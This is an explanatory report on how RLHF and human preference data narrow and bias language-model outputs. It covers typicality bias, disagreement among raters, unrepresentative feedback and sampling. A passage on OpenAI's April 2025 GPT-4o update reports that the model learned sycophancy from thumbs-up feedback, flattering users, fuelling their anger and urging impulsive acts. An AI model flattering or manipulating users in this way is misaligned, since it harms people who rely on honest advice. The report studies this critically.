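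Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the ranking does follow average value if the hidden differences act like random noise with the same distribution for every answer. Preferences about Pell Grants don't meet this condition, because people disagree about that information far more than about most other advice. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a vote doesn't record how strongly the rater feels. They note that giving less weight to intense preferences isn't always bad, since catering to whoever has the most extreme ones could be dangerous.

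Asking raters to choose from longer lists can make pooling worse. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "dog", "cat" and "feline" as guesses at someone's favourite pet. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" gets half the votes, while "cat" and "feline" get a quarter each. A reward model that treats every answer as a separate option would rate "dog" as twice as popular as "cat". In the paper's simulations, 60% of people preferred concise explanations to verbose ones. Models trained with standard RLHF learned to write only concise explanations when people compared two at a time, but only verbose ones when people chose from longer lists.

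### Repeated rounds of selection

The exponent can also become large over time without anyone choosing a small β. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which a model produces several outputs, a person picks one, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. Image generators supply this kind of data. For example, Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, users request a larger version of the one they like, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects those versions.

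In the analysis, people pick an output x with probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is its reward. When they choose among very many options, one round multiplies the probability of each output by e^r(x), apart from a factor that is the same for all outputs. After t rounds the multiplier is e^(t·r(x)), which is what RLHF with β = 1/t would produce. Ten rounds of fairly gentle selection therefore have the same effect as one round of RLHF at β = 0.1. Having fewer options slows this only slightly. If people chose between just two outputs each time, with an 80/20 preference for one over the other, ten rounds would still raise the favourite's share from 50% to 99.98%.

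Ferbach and colleagues proved that the variation in reward shrinks to zero as the rounds continue. The outputs may not all become identical, because the model keeps every output that ties for the highest reward, in the original proportions. But exact ties are unlikely when a reward model gives each answer its own decimal score. Mixing original data back in at every round limits how far the model moves from where it began. The proofs assume that each new model learns the selected outputs perfectly, so they are a better guide to the direction of change than to its speed.

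### Does real training behave like this?

The formulas describe the best solution to the training objective, but a developer may stop training long before the model reaches it. The standard Llama models that Xiao and colleagues trained stayed very close to their starting point. β is also hard to interpret by itself, because only the ratio of the reward to β matters. If a reward model halves every reward gap, β = 0.1 acts like β = 0.2, and a 60/40 split becomes 88/12 instead of 98/2. A reward model that exaggerates the gaps makes the split more lopsided.

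A model that falls short of the best solution can still lose variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers tasks where an answer either passes or fails. All passing answers earn the same reward, so the ideal solution would keep them in their original proportions. A real network may be unable to represent that solution exactly. With a small β, the objective then scores a version of the model higher if it passes slightly more often, even if it has narrowed to a few safe answers. This prediction is qualitative and applies most directly to tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

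Some of the disagreement that training removes is also worth removing. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed with each other 37% of the time, and they note that much of this is probably random error. If a quarter of raters rejected a correct answer only because they misread it, a model that matched their votes would give the wrong answer a quarter of the time, but amplifying the majority would correct the mistake. This works only if errors are independent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that independent errors tend to cancel out when a developer pools many judgements, while a shift that many raters share passes into the reward model, and training can then amplify it.

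There is a good case for always giving the majority's answer, even when the disagreement is genuine. Xu and colleagues call it the intended outcome for their concise explanations. If 60% of users want a concise explanation and the model cannot tell who they are, always being concise satisfies 60% of them. Being concise at random 60% of the time satisfies only 52%: 36% who want and get a concise answer, plus 16% who want and get a verbose one. But under the first policy, the other 40% never get what they want, however often they ask.

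Two theoretical papers measure RLHF's distortion, which is the highest average usefulness any model could achieve divided by the average usefulness that RLHF achieves. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) found that when users have different preferences, distortion can grow exponentially with how reliably people choose the answer they value more. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, ICML 2026) argues that this growth comes from a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the reference model produces. In a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards, distortion grows only in proportion to the reliability of people's choices when there is no mismatch, which is the best achievable up to a constant factor, and the loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

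This answers the claim that RLHF breaks down whenever people disagree, although developers do not always meet the condition. Xiao and colleagues, for example, trained Llama and OPT on comparisons of answers from Anthropic's models. Distortion, as Oko and colleagues use it, is also based on how useful answers are on average, not how varied they are, so a model that tells everyone the same well-liked story can score very well, even with users who have heard it before.

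## What do raters favour without saying so or noticing?

So far, this report has assumed that 60 raters prefer story A and 40 prefer story B, without asking why. Instructions explain some of these splits, since companies usually ask raters to favour answers that are helpful, truthful and harmless. But two stories can meet every instruction equally well, and the rater still has to pick one. The training data records that choice in the same form as a judgement about truth, whatever the rater's reason.

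### A taste for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that when answers are equal in quality, raters often favour the more familiar, predictable text. They call this tendency typicality bias.

The idea that raters may favour familiar answers comes from psychology. People tend to like things more if they have met them before (the mere-exposure effect). Things that come easily to mind seem more likely (the availability heuristic), and statements that are easy to read seem truer and better (processing fluency). People also look less critically at information that fits their expectations. These general findings about judgement do not show how strongly familiarity affects ratings of chatbot answers, so Zhang, Yu and colleagues turned the idea into a formula and tested it on rating data.

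They measure familiarity with a base model, which gives conventional text a high probability because it has learned from a vast amount of ordinary writing. The reward then has two parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_base(y|x)

Here r_true is the real quality of answer y to prompt x, π_base(y|x) is the answer's probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. The reward depends only on quality when α is zero, but when α is positive, the more conventional of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

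The best solution to the RLHF objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If the reference model is the base model itself, the typicality term adds another factor of π_base(y|x)^(α/β), and the trained model's probabilities are proportional to

π_base(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good answers, training raises the base model's probabilities to the power γ and rescales them to add up to 1. Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, so answers that were already common become more common.

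To estimate α, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score. The more typical answer in a pair tended to have the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An appendix to *Verbalized Sampling* reports somewhat lower estimates, 0.46 and 0.49, from a second analysis that used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness.

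Suppose a base model gives two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7. The odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5^6.7, or about 15 to 1, so the trained model gives the answers about 94% and 6% of the time. In the earlier examples, 60% of raters had to prefer story A to story B. Here the 60/40 split comes from the base model, and the raters contribute only a general preference for typical text.

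This example illustrates the mechanism but probably exaggerates the effect. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while Zhang, Yu and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word). For two answers of 100 tokens each, the fitted bias would be a hundred times weaker than the example assumes, so γ would be about 1.06 and a 60/40 split would become only about 61/39.

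The bias could still strongly affect whole styles of writing. Two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% are almost equally typical per token, but a plain story and an experimental one can differ much more. In the HelpSteer pairs, a difference of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied the odds of the higher helpfulness score by at least 1.42, equivalent to a 59/41 preference. If a reference model wrote half its stories in a familiar style and half in a style one standard deviation less typical, training at β = 0.1 would raise the familiar style's share to about 97%.

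### Is it typicality that raters reward?

Answers matched for correctness can still differ in other qualities that make an answer good. An answer that rambles or switches language halfway through may contain no false statements, but raters would mark it down as unhelpful, and a base model would assign it a low probability. Some of the estimated α could therefore reflect an ordinary preference for clear writing.

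The relationship may also not be linear. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites earlier research finding that text quality falls at both ends of the likelihood range, since very improbable text is often incoherent and very probable text is often dull. A single α fitted across all the pairs can't separate a dislike of incoherence from a liking for clichés, and only the liking for clichés would make good stories more alike.

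The other check in the appendix has a similar weakness. Five base models scored 2,500 preference pairs from each of four datasets and gave the preferred answer the higher probability about 52% to 62% of the time, which is modestly but consistently above chance. The check did not hold quality fixed, and GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the datasets.

Much current feedback comes from AI models, so it also matters whether they share the bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with short stories and two families of models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers have released a version from each stage of training. Each version judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family, and the researchers estimated how much its choices depended on predictability, with length held constant.

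The judge models' choices between stories depended very little on how predictable the stories were. When asked which story was better, the OLMo-2 base model leaned towards the more predictable one by about 2 percentage points on an average pair, and the Zephyr base model did not lean that way. Later training did not increase any judge's preference for predictable stories by as much as one point in the central estimate, but ten writing prompts were too few to rule out an increase of up to about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. Training made the judges more sensitive to the length of the stories and the order in which they appeared.

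The two results are compatible, because these were small models judging fiction and the HelpSteer raters were people judging a broad mix of answers. But a developer who replaces human raters with AI judges may be swapping one unstated preference for others.

### Words that raters slightly prefer

HelpSteer lets researchers look for typicality bias only in ratings that people gave for other reasons. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, instead ran an experiment to find out why assistants overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". They suspected that raters prefer such words, but too slightly for anyone to have noticed.

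Juzek and Ward first had two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, the base model and the assistant, continue almost 10,000 abstracts of medical papers. The assistant used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often as the base model and "underscore" almost 30 times as often. They then generated many versions of new abstracts and chose 30 pairs in which both versions had the same topic and about the same length, but one had far more of the words that the assistant used more often than the base model. They left out the best-known of these words, including "delve", because readers might have recognized them.

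Juzek and Ward recruited people online from countries where AI companies often hire raters, and asked them which of two versions of a text they preferred. Excluding careless participants removed almost half of the possible ratings and left 4,039. In 52.4% of these, participants preferred the version with more of the assistant's words.

The hypothesis predicts a small lean like this, but the evidence for the lean is weaker than it looks. The main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received at least 125 ratings. A second analysis accounted for these repeated ratings and again put the share at 52.4%, but Juzek and Ward reported only that this differs from zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a true share of 50% is within the margin of error.

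The assistant's use of "nuanced" increased more than its use of any other word. Yet when the version with more of the assistant's words contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Perhaps people had come to associate the word with chatbots by then. If the raters behind Llama reacted the same way, their preferences could not explain why the model uses "nuanced" so much.

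### What seven datasets reward

Juzek and Ward had to decide in advance what to look for. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that finds the features automatically and applied it to seven preference datasets: Anthropic's HH-RLHF; votes from Reddit; LMArena, a public site where people compare two models' answers; PRISM and Community Alignment, which collected conversations about values; PKU-SafeRLHF; and the Tülu 3 mixture. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, because correctness would have dominated the raters' choices.

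The method first converts both answers in each pair into embeddings and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from a list of 32 features, using only about four for any one pair. Each feature is at first just a pattern in the numbers, so GPT-5 reads five pairs in which it is especially strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results don't match the original pattern. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

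These simple features captured about two-thirds of the improvement over guessing that a full reward model achieved. Some of the effects were large:

| Feature of the answer | Dataset | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Headings, lists and bold text (Markdown) | LMArena | +19 |
| Refuses the request | LMArena | −31 |
| Optimistic framing without criticism | Community Alignment | +12 |
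| Off-the-beaten-path recommendations | Community Alignment | −7 |
| Emphasis on sustainability | Community Alignment | −34 |
| Uncertainty instead of a direct answer | HH-RLHF | −14 |
| Informal language or slang | Reddit | +7 |

The result for off-the-beaten-path recommendations is the closest to typicality bias. The 7-point gap means that people chose the more conventional recommendation about 53.5% of the time, all else being equal. If a reference model made both kinds equally often, training on that preference at β = 0.1 would raise the conventional share to about 80%. This could happen even if few raters were opposed to unusual restaurants or thought of themselves that way.

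Preferences often differ between datasets, however. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena's users strongly preferred an informal tone, but in PRISM informality had the largest negative effect of the features that Movva and colleagues compared across datasets. Only the preferences for direct, relevant answers and for structured formatting were consistent across the datasets. These differences count against a universal taste that every group of raters passes on to every model. If companies train on data with conflicting preferences, those preferences should make their models differ, so only the shared ones could help make different companies' models alike.

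Raters within one dataset also disagree. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers written in paragraphs instead of bullet points had a win rate 48 points lower, one of the strongest effects in the study. But Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the raters preferred paragraphs, and a reward model trained on the pooled choices would not reflect that minority's preference.

Movva and colleagues also showed that a pattern in the labels can shape a reward model. LMArena's users disliked refusals, even of requests for toxic or illegal content. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which this feature was strongest, then trained a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B. It scored 46.2% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%, compared with 8.9% without the reversal. Its scores on other skills, including mathematics, stayed within the margin of error.

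This suggests that developers can correct an unwanted preference once they know about it. But they must also recognize it as unwanted, which is easier when raters vote for toxic content than when they vote for a popular restaurant. A vote for the restaurant looks like good judgement, and it becomes a problem only when the model recommends the same restaurant to everyone.

### Do raters know why they choose?

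All the effects in the table are correlations between features and people's choices. They don't show that people chose because of those features, much less that people were unaware of their reasons.

The raters tended to reject answers that mentioned sustainability, probably because the mentions were irrelevant. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that the answers had brought up sustainability in reply to prompts that had nothing to do with it. The correlation alone could be misread as a sign that the raters cared little about the environment, although 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model might still learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, even where it is relevant, and so acquire a bias that the raters didn't have.

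For part of Community Alignment, raters explained their choices in writing, so Movva and colleagues could compare these explanations with the features their method had found. A language model checked 5,000 pairs to see whether the rater's explanation matched any of the roughly four features active in that pair. It did in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features. Raters therefore often named something that the method had found without seeing their explanations, which suggests that they have some insight into their choices. The other 40% of cases are not evidence of unconscious motives, because many explanations were short and the method can miss what mattered to the rater.

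The reason people give for a choice may be plausible without being the cause. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but explained their choice by citing differences between the pairs and never mentioned position.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted a related experiment to RLHF. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, this page showed the answer they had rejected and labelled it as their choice. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer explaining that people call Lucifer the morning star because of the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer instead, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant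 praised it as specific and accurate.

This is good evidence that people can invent a written justification afterwards, but weaker evidence about the original choices. The participants could not see both answers when they wrote their explanations, and someone can have a good reason for a choice and forget it a minute later. Some explanations even fitted the answer the participant had originally chosen, although the participant had not reported a swap. Companies don't normally swap raters' answers, so the 91% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

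That raters unconsciously prefer familiar text therefore remains an inference. The HelpSteer analysis found a correlation between typicality and helpfulness scores, and psychological research makes an unnoticed preference a plausible explanation. To test this directly, researchers would have to vary an answer's familiarity while keeping its quality the same, then find out whether raters knew what had influenced them. Juzek and Ward did something like the first part, but their participants only clicked on the abstract they preferred, so the study doesn't show whether they knew why they preferred it.

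Whether raters know why they prefer a response doesn't affect training, because the label is the same either way, but it does matter to a developer who wants to change the labels. Raters who know they favour bullet points can follow an instruction to ignore formatting, but an instruction may do little about a preference they don't know they have.

### When the same person gives different answers

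Some ratings may not reflect any preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that their answers can change from one occasion to the next. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in two datasets in which raters gave scores from 0 to 100.

In PRISM, some people scored exactly the same answer to the same prompt more than once. One of them gave a chatbot's routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one rater gave 100 to a dangerous request about a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. Across pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

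Errors like these may not cancel out, because they are not always random. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of the prompts. Choosing whose ratings to keep can therefore introduce or remove a slant.

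Part of this link could be an artefact of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The change in verdicts also does not show that the remaining raters were right. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

Random inconsistency in raters' choices should make a model's outputs less uniform. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the labels on a random share of the pairs. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers for a small reward model, and swapping about 33% did the same for a larger one. Smaller gaps act like a larger β, so the trained model would stay closer to its reference model.

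A reward model can, however, strongly favour a feature even when its training labels contain no information about what people preferred. When Wu swapped half the labels, which removed that information, the scores still rose with the length of the answer. The correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.16 when the labels were intact.

### Choosing between acceptable answers

A rater who thinks two answers are equally good usually still has to choose one. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the term "preference-validity compression" for the loss that occurs when several acceptable answers are reduced to a single winner. Their example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. Many people would say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, but 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia, is also reasonable.

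To see how often this happens, Chua and colleagues let raters accept all, some or none of the answers instead of forcing them to choose. Twenty Malaysian participants judged AI answers to 107 prompts on local topics, with three answers per prompt and three people per answer. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority of their raters. A system that kept only the most widely accepted answer would have discarded the other acceptable ones.

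The percentage follows almost entirely from how readily participants accepted answers, so it is little evidence about particular prompts. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The experiment therefore shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but not that they agree on which ones.

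Its account of what gets lost also depends on how ties are broken. Answers in position A won on 57 prompts and answers in position C on only 14, although a majority accepted the A answer on 79 prompts and the C answer on 73. Ties for first place are common with three people judging each answer, so some of A's lead may come from the tie-breaking rule.

Chua and colleagues did not train a model, and RLHF does not simply keep the winning answer. If raters chose at random between two acceptable answers, both would get the same score and training would not change their proportions. Forced choices become a problem when raters consistently lean the same way, perhaps because of a slight preference for familiar text or neat formatting that they would set aside if one answer were clearly better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe typicality bias as this kind of tiebreaker. It should matter most for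 requests such as "Tell me a story", where many answers are about equally good.

### Do ordinary ratings carry cultural views?

If ratings contain preferences that raters never state, they might also reflect the raters' broader outlook. When people in two countries rate answers about cooking or travel, their choices could, in principle, later affect what a model says about religion or politics.

A small experiment looked for this effect and did not find it. Researchers trained four copies of a half-billion-parameter model, each on ratings from people in one country (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico). They used about 600 preference pairs per country, all from conversations that PRISM's organisers had not steered towards values or controversial topics. They tested each copy on questions from international opinion surveys. No copy matched the opinions of its own country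 reliably better than those of the other three. All four were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion.

The ratings affected style a little. The copy trained on American ratings used more colons, and the one trained on British ratings used more question marks. These differences were so slight that a classifier correctly identified which copy had produced a text only 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

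The experiment was too small to rule out an effect in commercial models, which have far more parameters and learn from far more ratings. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found that a biased AI judge's labels on neutral content could shift another model's stated preferences, which is some evidence that labels can carry unrelated preferences. Nobody has shown that human raters' labels carry their cultural views in this way.

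## Whose preferences are collected, and what are they allowed to choose between?

If raters pass on tastes they never state, it matters whether other people share those tastes. The hired raters who compare answers are far fewer than the people who use a chatbot, and only some of those users click a feedback button. A model's outputs also reach people who don't use chatbots, such as someone who reads an AI summary above their search results.

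### The people companies hire

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues described the raters behind InstructGPT, about 40 contractors whom OpenAI found through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey. Among the respondents, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Roughly three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and 17 had a university degree.

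This group was not a cross-section of any country. OpenAI's earlier raters, who compared summaries for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), were more likely to be White and American. A company's pool of raters can change a lot within two years, and any taste peculiar to the pool may change with it.

OpenAI chose the InstructGPT contractors partly for how often they ranked answers as its own researchers did, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. This screening could exclude people with unusual tastes. But a second group, hired through the same two companies without the screening, agreed with each other slightly more often (77%) than the screened contractors did (73%). Reward models also predicted the choices of contractors whose data they had not been trained on with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose data they had been trained on. InstructGPT had apparently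 not just learned the quirks of a few individuals. These results don't show whether people recruited elsewhere would have agreed, since every contractor came through the same two companies.

The contractors also worked within limits that other people set. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. For the training data, they told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who had been admitted from a waiting list that started with the company's own employees. At least 96% of the data was in English. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor judge each comparison, so it could not tell which prompts the contractors disagreed on.

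Much less is public about newer raters. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba had published about six families of models, and found little about how the companies select raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data. Today's raters could be either more or less representative than the InstructGPT group.

### Users, and the few who click

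ChatGPT's users are far more varied than 40 contractors. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than a billion users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users mainly write in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, and that people with typically feminine names now account for most of the usage. The gender figure is inferred from names and leaves out those that could not be classified.

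Users still differ from the general public, most clearly in age. People under 35 sent the largest share of messages in early 2026, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), although older people's share was growing. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 57% of those under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over.

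About half of the adults never used any chatbot, and six in ten of these non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason. But 60% of all adults said they read AI summaries in search results, so at least roughly one adult in ten must read text from a model without using a chatbot. These people contribute nothing to a chatbot's user feedback.

Most users give very little feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined nine weeks of conversations with Cider Chat, an assistant for programmers. The 372 users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) looked for feedback in users' messages and found praise or thanks in only 1.25% of them, because satisfied users often just leave.

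Rare signals can still be useful for training if a product has enough users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on heart reactions, which are also sparse but tend to correlate with long-term satisfaction. A low click rate is a problem because some kinds of answer attract more clicks than others, so the clicks are not a random sample of what users think.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in a live product, notes that users often ignored the feedback buttons when a model asked a clarifying question, then clicked when it gave a concrete answer. They also tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when models were thanking them or wishing them good night. A model that learned to predict thumbs-up would therefore favour wordy answers over questions, and flattery over plain speech. Because of these biases and a failed experiment, the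 developers used the predictions only to help rank candidate answers, not as a direct reward. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that treating silence as disapproval would introduce another error, since someone who does nothing may have liked the answer.

Some users also give feedback more often than others. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely to use the thumbs buttons, and people who had worked with AI or data-science tools were more likely to write comments, though both links were weak. The survey is a poor guide to who gives feedback in general, because its respondents came from social media, AI forums and a site that pays people to take part in studies, and more than three-quarters of them were under 35. Most had given feedback before. Of the 78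 who had not, about a third didn't know they could.

The feedback buttons let people express only a few things. At the time, users could mark an answer as good or bad, add a comment, or compare a regenerated answer with the original. They could not change a rating later or discuss it with other users. Only 29% of respondents had written a comment, and few of them had done so mainly to raise a social or ethical concern. A user tired of lighthouse stories could click thumbs-down on the latest one, but the click would not show that the problem was its similarity to the previous nine.

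### From an even split to a single answer

Suppose a chatbot sometimes shows its users two answers, one with a list and one in paragraphs, and asks which they prefer. Half of its users open it every day, and 80% of them prefer the list. The other half use it occasionally, and only 20% of them prefer the list. The user base as a whole is evenly divided. But the daily users see more answers and supply 70% of the votes, so pooled support for the list is

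0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

With β = 0.1 and a reference model that writes lists half the time, the amplification formula predicts that 62% pooled support leads the trained model to write lists about 99% of the time. If the two groups had voted equally often, the model would still write lists half the time. If daily users had supplied 55% of the votes, pooled support would have been 53%, and the model would write lists about 77% of the time.

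The uneven turnout determines which format wins, but it doesn't make the outputs uniform. If 62% of all users preferred lists, a representative sample would also lead the model to write lists 99% of the time. If occasional users supplied 70% of the votes instead, the model would write lists less than 1% of the time. Two companies with opposite skews would each produce uniform outputs, but their models would differ from each other. So unrepresentative voters can help explain why different companies' models are alike only if the voters lean the same way at each company.

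A developer who knows which group each vote came from can correct the imbalance. Counting each daily user's vote as 5/7 of a vote and each occasional user's as 5/3 would restore the even split. This doesn't work for anonymous votes, or for differences between users that nobody recorded. Giving some people's votes more weight than others' can also be defensible. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, the preferences of raters from that group might deserve more weight.

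### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that millions of people were using in ChatGPT, and added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a new reward signal. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

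OpenAI's checks before the launch did not stop it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none that OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. The company also ran A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare the results with the old one. Those users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the other results were positive.

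The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI clearly saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B tests were a weak check on this change because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of data OpenAI had just added to the reward. If people tend to click thumbs-up on flattery, a more flattering model will do better in both training and the test.

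The episode is good evidence that user feedback can shift a deployed model, even for people who never give any. It doesn't show that an unrepresentative user base was responsible, because OpenAI's account doesn't break down who gave feedback, and a representative sample of the public might have enjoyed the flattery just as much. OpenAI also made several changes at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the feedback contributed. And sycophancy can even make outputs less uniform, because a model that agrees with everyone will give opposite answers to people with opposite opinions.

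### Does it matter who the raters are?

Measuring how much the choice of raters matters requires ratings from many kinds of people and a record of who gave each one. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected both in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples from the United States and Britain matched to census data on age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant described their background and values, then held about six conversations with chatbots. Participants chose their own topics, but the researchers asked for two conversations about something important to them and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

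The models' rankings varied depending on who rated them. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa than it did overall. Chance accounts for some of these differences, since samples of 100 people were too small to separate the top ten models reliably.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when one group chooses a model for everybody. They drew a random group of participants, found the model that group rated highest on average, and checked how well it suited other people. In the American data, small groups were more likely than large ones to choose a model that people liked less on average. Groups of 100 men chose worse for the population than representative groups of 100 did. Groups of 100 White participants chose better than representative groups for the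 population on average, but worse for people who were not White.

No choice of raters could have satisfied everyone. When the most popular model in the American sample was one of four options, people rated it highest about 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected if they had no preference between models, but more than half the time they still preferred one of the other three.

These results concern a choice between finished models, which is much cruder than training. They show that who the raters are can affect who benefits, but they don't show whether it affects how uniform a model's outputs become. PRISM covers 75 countries, but its participants all spoke English, worked on the same paid-research site, and were disproportionately White, Western and educated.

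### When no answer on offer fits

PRISM collected preferences from a wider range of people, but each model still wrote its answers in its usual way. Zhang and colleagues, who compared people's values with those of model responses, argue that this limits what a developer can learn from even an ideal panel. In the first section's example, a user is struggling with a loss. A rater who would want a reply that draws on their faith can't vote for one if all four answers are secular. They will pick the best of the four, which adds a vote for a secular reply to the data.

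The researchers avoided this problem in their five-country survey by preparing the answers by hand. The polling company YouGov recruited a representative sample in each country, for a total of 15,000 participants. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, with four answers to each. Two expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the default response from Llama 3.3 70B.

Most prompts contrasted either traditional values with secular ones or an emphasis on security with an emphasis on self-expression. Each choice was scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and each person's averages determined their position on the two scales. In each country, scores centred near the midpoint, but a substantial share of people leaned in each direction.

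The first section reported that the models' English responses matched only 41% of people's scores. Zhang and colleagues calculated this figure by finding the lowest model score on each scale and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. This method favours the models, because it also counts anyone who was more secular or self-expressive than all of them. But the survey probably exaggerates how much people differ. About 70% of the prompts concerned these two scales, so a person's two scores together rested on about 14 choices, or fewer if they sometimes picked the default response, which the main analysis excludes. With so few choices, people's scores would vary even if their preferences were identical. The models' scores would vary less because they were averaged over all the relevant prompts. Still, chance can't easily explain why people's scores centred on balanced answers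 and the models' scores on secular and self-expressive ones.

The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some of them moved towards tradition and security. The 41% figure therefore doesn't describe what chatbots give the many people who use them in other languages.

### Negatively correlated sampling

Developers usually produce the answers for raters by sampling independently from a model several times. Zhang and colleagues tested this method with their 60 prompts. On average across the models, only 15% of sets of four answers contained at least one with traditional values, and 30% contained at least one that emphasised security.

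If a model writes a traditional answer with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent answers is traditional is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a set of four answers has a 15% chance of including a traditional one, the chance p that any single answer is traditional is about 4%. If p were the same for every prompt, a developer would need to show raters about 23 answers to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one.

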